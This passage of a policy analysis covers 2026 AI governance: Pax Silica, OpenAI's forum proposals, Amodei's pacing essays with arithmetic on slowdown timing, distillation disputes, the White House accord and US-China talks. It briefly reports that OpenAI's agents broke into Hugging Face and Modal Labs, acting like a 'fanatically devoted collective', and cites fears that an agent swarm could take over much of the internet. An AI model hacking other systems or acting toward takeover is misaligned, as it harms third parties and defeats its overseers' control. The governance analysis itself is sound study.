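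The declaration brings in countries that had little say at Évian. South Korea and the Emirates are home to five of the leading non-US developers, none of which appeared on the G7 guest lists. The declaration does not give these developers a seat either, though they may benefit if membership makes it easier to buy American chips.

If Taiwan's separate endorsement is counted, Pax Silica also includes the main chip-supplying governments that Belfield's chip treaty would need. But the San Francisco Declaration is about protecting technology, and VOA's account of it mentions no safety standard that a country could meet in return for chips. Stopping chip smuggling may affect how much computing power DeepSeek has, but not whether it tests its next model for dangerous capabilities.

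The US government said at the launch that the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the November declaration by opposing closed groupings and ideological divisions. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise worried that Pax Silica and WAICO together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. Membership does not divide neatly along those lines, since Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July, and Kenya belongs to WAICO although it helped found the network of safety institutes.

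### OpenAI's proposals for a forum

OpenAI proposed another body, and its proposal changed considerably between May and July 2026. On 13 May its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a global organisation led by the United States with China as a member (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026)). In Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*, he compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency and suggests building it by linking the American testing centre, CAISI, with safety institutes in other countries.

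At Évian in June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum to set accepted testing standards and analyze risks impartially. OpenAI's Chris Lehane described the forum as a place for "the different democratic countries", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). He hoped that agreed standards would help those countries keep access to frontier models.

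In his Financial Times article of 1 July, Altman again called for the United States to be in charge. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him as offering the technology to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules". He also pointed out that the atomic agency had worked while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals, which suggests that he wanted to include rivals.

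China is not an equal of the United States in any of these versions. It is a member of an American-led body in May, apparently outside in June, and free to join on American terms in July. The comparison with the atomic agency is therefore misleading, because the United States does not formally lead that agency. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney suggested a different model, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. The G20 created it, and China is a member. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reported that in September Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing a similar "technology stability board" with G7 colleagues. It would evaluate models before release, but nobody had launched it.

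Access to American models is a real incentive for countries without comparable models, but a weak one for China, whose models are only months behind. Chinese open-weight models also weaken the incentive for other countries, because a government that dislikes the forum's rules can download one, such as Kimi K3, instead.

The American government can also block access that a company has promised. Days before the summit, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. It restored Fable 5 around the beginning of July. The policy researcher Andrea Renda told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". They discussed a scheme in which trusted countries or companies would keep access, but Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* objects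 that this would rank America's allies by how far Washington trusts them. OpenAI could not protect a member of its forum from such an order. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that Altman told the leaders his company "will be governed by the laws of the United States".

Non-US developers also worry about who controls the standards. Mistral's Arthur Mensch told POLITICO that owning and enforcing standards is one way for a country to make itself unassailable in foreign markets. He was responding to the idea of an American-led standards body, which several people in the room supported, including Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Mensch has a commercial interest in saying this, but the danger is real. If the standards required tests that OpenAI already runs and Mistral would have to build from scratch, they would favour OpenAI even if they looked neutral.

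### Whether companies should have seats

Kirton argues for inviting companies because none of the leaders is an expert on AI and all know little about recent developments. They had just learned from Anthropic's Mythos model how vulnerable their computer systems were. Developers know what their unreleased models can do, and officials may otherwise find out too late. Executives who help design a standard may also be more willing to follow it, and they can say immediately if a proposed test is impossible.

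The main objection is that companies should not write the rules meant to restrain them. Behram (2026), in *The Company They Keep*, observes that a forum that until recently treated these people as subjects of regulation now courts them as guests. Altman himself warned the leaders not to hand their responsibilities to "AI labs like mine". At the WAICO launch in Shanghai, UN secretary-general António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

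A Brookings commentary proposes a reasonable compromise in which G7 leaders would accept the executives' offer to help set standards, provided that governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. Developers could then supply information and criticism while governments made the decisions.

A forum meant to protect G7 countries' networks from Chinese attacks can reasonably leave out Z.ai and Moonshot, but if the purpose is to set safety standards for the most capable models, those two have a stronger claim to a place than Salesforce or Synthesia. Inviting them would let other governments question them directly about GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, though it would not bind them. Neither company was invited to Évian. They might decline an invitation, or Beijing might not let them attend.

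## September to December 2026: calls to slow down and the talks between Washington and Beijing

In the summer and autumn of 2026, executives who had competed for years began to say that AI was advancing too fast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most detailed proposal, which was for American companies to slow down, but not so much that Chinese companies would overtake them. The official results were more modest, with six American companies signing a voluntary accord and Washington and Beijing agreeing to hold talks and tell each other about AI incidents. None of this imposes a legal duty on any developer, American or foreign.

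### The letter and the essay

Employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories at launch, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies such as London's Inherent Laboratories. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 a few days later. A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face and had also hacked Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

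The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the idea in similar terms. Its statement, reproduced in the blogger Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more worried in a podcast quoted by Axios, where he said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

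Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He did not propose to stop training models. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. His plan has three steps:

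1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
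3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A Chinese organisation such as Concordia AI could do this work at DeepSeek, which seems unlikely to give badges to METR's staff. Foreigners would then have to trust the Chinese organisation's reports.

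The second step would in principle include Mistral, Cohere, Naver and LG, which are all in democratic countries. But a limit on how fast the leaders may advance does not restrict a company that is half a year behind them. The word "frontier" caused the same problem in the Seoul commitments.

Altman and Elon Musk replied quickly. Altman agreed with the call for pacing and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* says the head of Google DeepMind also backed the essay. DeepMind is the only one of these developers based outside the United States, but its owner is American.

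### Curbs and negotiations

Amodei asks nothing of Chinese developers directly. He asks democratic governments to hold them back and, at the same time, to negotiate with Beijing. The curbs he wants, as The Indian Express lists them, are:

- continued restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment;
- tougher action against chip smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad;
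- better protection against the theft of models;
- measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of someone else's.

Amodei's reason is that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If those projects avoided an accident, he thinks they could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

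He also believes that if the United States widened its lead over the next three to five years, both sides would have more room to agree on limits later. Anthropic had already made a similar argument in a post about two possible futures in 2028. It thinks safety talks with China are more likely to succeed in the better one, where Washington has tightened export controls and disrupted distillation.

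Bauschard, who writes about education and debate, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei has not explained how a lead in models turns into military domination. A country still has to find the minerals, build the factories and make the drones, and China may be stronger in manufacturing even if America has the better model. He makes a fair point that a "lead" can mean a few points on an index or the ability to disable another country's defences. Amodei's fear depends on the second meaning, which most available measurements don't capture because they measure the first.

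### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, Bauschard reports. Some arithmetic shows how little time that is.

Suppose that the frontier gains 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the rate that Epoch AI has measured since 2024. Followers improve at the same rate but are four months behind, so they trail by

15 × 4/12 = 5 points.

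Now the leaders halve their pace to 7.5 points a year and the followers carry on at 15. The followers catch up by 7.5 points a year, and the gap closes after

5 / 7.5 ≈ 0.67 years,

or eight months. After a year, the former followers would be 2.5 points ahead.

The result does not depend on the index's scale. If followers trail by *L* months and the leaders slow to a fraction *f* of their old pace, the gap closes after

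T = L / (1 − f)

months. With the seven-month average lag in Epoch AI's older comparison of Chinese and American models, halving the pace would give 14 months instead of eight. The figures are rough. Epoch AI measured the recent four-month gap between open and closed models as 8 points, more than a steady 15 a year would produce, and closing 8 points would take about 13 months.

The more important result is how much delay the leaders get in return for their lead. In the eight months at half pace they make four months' progress, so they arrive four months later than they would have. Slowing down less makes the lead last longer, and stopping completely uses it up sooner, but the delay at the moment when the followers catch up is the same in every case:

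(1 − f) × T = L.

A one-sided slowdown can therefore gain four to seven months before the lead is gone. Scher and colleagues' estimate that an American halt would delay superintelligence by about six months is in the same range. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. The present lead is too short for that, which explains why he wants governments both to restrict China and to negotiate with it. Restrictions would increase *L*, and negotiations could persuade the followers to slow down too.

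### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation assumes the leaders would otherwise have kept gaining 15 points a year, but Amodei says progress has accelerated drastically since the summer. If the leaders were on course for 30 points a year and the followers for 15, halving the leaders' pace would only stop the gap from growing. An American slowdown would then reduce the American lead much less than the eight-month figure suggests, unless Chinese developers had found the same way to accelerate.

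It also assumes that someone can determine what half pace is. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause" as a goal. Companies could instead limit something easier to measure, such as computing power, but better algorithms would gradually weaken that limit.

Above all, the calculation assumes that followers do not depend on the leaders' models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that they do, and that China would slow down if American companies did, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to work with.

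A small change to the formula shows how much this matters. Let *d* be the share of the followers' progress that comes from the leaders' models, and suppose that this share slows in proportion to the leaders. The gap then closes after

T = L / ((1 − f)(1 − d)),

and the delay bought is L / (1 − d). For leaders at half pace, the results are:

| Share of followers' progress that depends on leaders | Gap closes, four-month lag | Gap closes, seven-month lag | Delay bought |
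|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 months | 14 months | 4 to 7 months |
| a quarter | 11 months | 19 months | 5 to 9 months |
| half | 16 months | 28 months | 8 to 14 months |
| all | never | never | no limit |

A four-month lead would give the leaders a full year only if two thirds of the followers' progress depended on them. With a seven-month lead, about 40% would be enough. The formula is somewhat too optimistic, because followers could keep learning for months from models the leaders had already released.

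### The distillation dispute

Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. American officials, security agencies and developers have accused Chinese companies of this, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, and the US government calls it "industrial-scale" theft.

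American companies disagree about how to respond. In July Anthropic did not sign a statement that invoked a tradition of "learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies". Three days later, Willison reports, the company published its own position, calling for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but denying that it had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models.

Anthropic's two claims about China are in some tension. The more Chinese companies rely on distilling American models, the more slowly they could catch up during an American slowdown. If Anthropic is right that distillation is a large part of China's progress, it has less reason to fear slowing down first. Amodei could reply that even a follower that depends on American models for half its progress will catch up in 16 months. He could also argue that preventing distillation works better than tolerating it.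 If a quarter of Chinese progress came from distillation and the United States cut it off completely, Chinese developers would continue at three quarters of their old pace, and a four-month lead would take 16 months to close instead of 11.

That assumes Chinese developers could not replace what they had lost. If they developed their own methods and returned to full speed, the United States would be back to eight months, and its own slowdown would no longer slow them. The case for a crackdown is strongest if Chinese developers depend heavily on American models and would take years to end that dependence. The public accusations do not establish whether either condition holds.

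Washington had done little about distillation by mid-September. Lawmakers were considering penalties, but the administration had neither sanctioned the companies involved nor put them on the entity list, which restricts exports to named organisations. It had also refrained from harsher measures against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia, NDTV reports, and Chinese companies could still rent the best American chips in data centres there. President Trump kept export controls on the most advanced chips but was open to selling Nvidia's H200. Beijing, which wants to build up its own chip industry, had avoided buying the H200.

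Much of this restraint came from American dependence on China's rare earths. American manufacturers need them for missiles, drones and other products, and China had agreed the year before to keep supplying them in return for lower tariffs. American data centres also contain many Chinese components. This dependence made Washington hesitant to punish Chinese developers, whatever it thought of their safety.

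These curbs would also give Chinese developers no reason to behave more safely. The chip restrictions would apply to Z.ai, despite its recent safety work, just as they would to a company that tested nothing. Belfield's proposed chip treaty would let China regain access to chips by accepting inspections, but Amodei's curbs include no such offer.

### China's replies

China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, answered in an editorial on 14 September. It called the remarks by Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The newspaper compared the three companies' plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and said a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is "not quite global". It also argued that Washington's restrictions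 were moving from chips to software because chip curbs had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests.

The complaint about exclusion fits Amodei's second step better than his third, which is an attempt to include China. He also says the steps need not happen strictly in order. But the essay supports the newspaper's suspicion about dominance. Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", and China would be negotiating limits while the other side tried to weaken China's position.

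Beijing does acknowledge the danger. On the day of the editorial, TC260 published the third edition of its governance framework, which warns about recursive self-improvement, one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. China Daily also called for cooperation "where neither can manage the consequences alone" and welcomed the planned talks on AI safety. The two sides have enough in common to discuss loss of control, but they disagree about whether China has to accept second place beforehand.

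### What China might agree to

Peter Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, that Beijing will never accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently behind. He still wants the United States to threaten "throttling", but as a way to get a mutual deal. Such a threat is useful only if Washington is willing to withdraw it once China agrees. Amodei, by contrast, wants to keep the export controls while the two governments talk.

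A large American lead, which Amodei considers a margin of safety, could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to human-level AI might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute describes such situations as a game between a leader and a laggard. The New Indian Express summarises its four variables: the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Depending on their values, the players end up in one of four situations:

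- Both prefer to pause and do so ("Safe Harmony").
- Both race ("Preemption").
- Both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat ("Trust").
- The leader pauses, and the laggard sprints to overtake it ("Subversion").

The columnist thinks Amodei is worried about Subversion and has chosen the wrong remedy. In the model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, and restricting its chips does not change its view. Evidence about accidents might therefore do more to end Subversion than export controls, yet according to the column Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. A model with four variables cannot show that chip controls are useless, especially since the capability gap is one of those variables. But the argument for sharing more evidence does not depend on the model,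 because TC260 evidently follows foreign incidents and already cites similar ones in its framework.

Amodei suggests four levels of agreement with China, from the narrowest to the broadest:

1. a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons;
2. tests of powerful models before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks;
3. a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement;
4. a full pause, which he considers unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify.

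In the near term, the second level would change the most for developers outside the United States. Chinese regulators already assess public chatbots before release, so Beijing could carry out its side of the agreement by adding biology and cyberattacks to its list of 31 risks. Chinese law would then require DeepSeek and Z.ai to do something similar to what American companies have promised voluntarily. But the agreement would have to define when a model counts as released. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the assessment by publishing the weights without offering a public chatbot.

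The speed limit would be much harder to check. Amodei compares it to the SALT agreements, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests for a similar reason, because other countries could not detect them from a distance. By that standard, the first agreements should cover what the other side can observe. This includes open-weight models once they are public, since foreign institutes already test them.

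### The White House accord

Trump rejected the call to slow down. Within three days of the essay's publication, he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Dave Karpf (2026), a scholar of political communication, was suspicious for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agrees that competition encourages companies to take risks but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He wants public rules for the leading companies, not self-regulation. China Daily was similarly suspicious of these companies' motives, but it was defending their Chinese competitors.

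On 29 September, Trump nevertheless signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies promised four layers of oversight:

1. controls that monitor models during training and deployment, for example for chemical and biological dangers, and keep them from hacking other systems;
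2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no common auditor or standard way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can choose its own auditor, and no agency will check the results. The companies are to meet regularly to write standards and best practices. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

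No company based outside the United States signed, although Google's signature presumably extends to DeepMind. In 2023, Cohere and Stability AI had joined the Biden White House's commitments within two months. Under the accord, "every company" training frontier models is responsible for controlling them, which would include Moonshot and Mistral, but only the six signatories promised to act on that responsibility. If the signatories write the standards at their meetings, foreign developers may later have to follow rules they had no part in making. At the G7 summit, Mistral's chief executive had raised this worry about an American-led standards body.

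Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei had wanted binding rules since before the accord. In June, he compared AI models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and proposed compulsory testing by a qualified third party for every model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government would be able to block a model whose risks were unacceptable.

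In November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up to his earlier essay. It outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. He also repeats that authoritarian states must not "build AI first" and that a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable.

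A federal law of this kind could affect foreign developers more than the state laws do. California can fine a company but cannot block its model, whereas under the June proposal the federal government could keep an unsafe foreign service off the American market. Much would depend on the compute threshold, because at the state laws' figure of 10²⁶ FLOP, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 would be exempt from the tests, as they are from California's law. A speed limit in American law would not slow down a laboratory in Beijing or Paris, so unless other governments adopted the same limit, Congress would be imposing the one-sided slowdown whose drawbacks Amodei warns about.

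### The talks between governments

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in 2024 and returned to the subject around Xi Jinping's visit to the White House on 24 September 2026. The next day, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, Reuters reported. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American term soon became official vocabulary. On 29 September an executive order directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows.

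In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the incident hotline. The hotline is the part of the official talks closest to what both he and his critics want, because each government could learn from accidents in the other country's laboratories. The Institute for Progress, in Washington, recommends extending the dialogue beyond incidents, with the two governments writing joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and preparing ways to verify compliance. Countries with national AI institutes would work together on the same problems, which could give Britain, South Korea and Japan some influence over rules that the United States and China might otherwise settle between themselves.

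The hotline connects governments, so a developer has to tell its own government about an incident before that government can pass the information on. Chinese law already requires developers to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. The largest American developers must report critical safety incidents to California, but none of the accord's four layers includes reports to the federal government. If agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese company, the US government might learn of it from the Chinese government.
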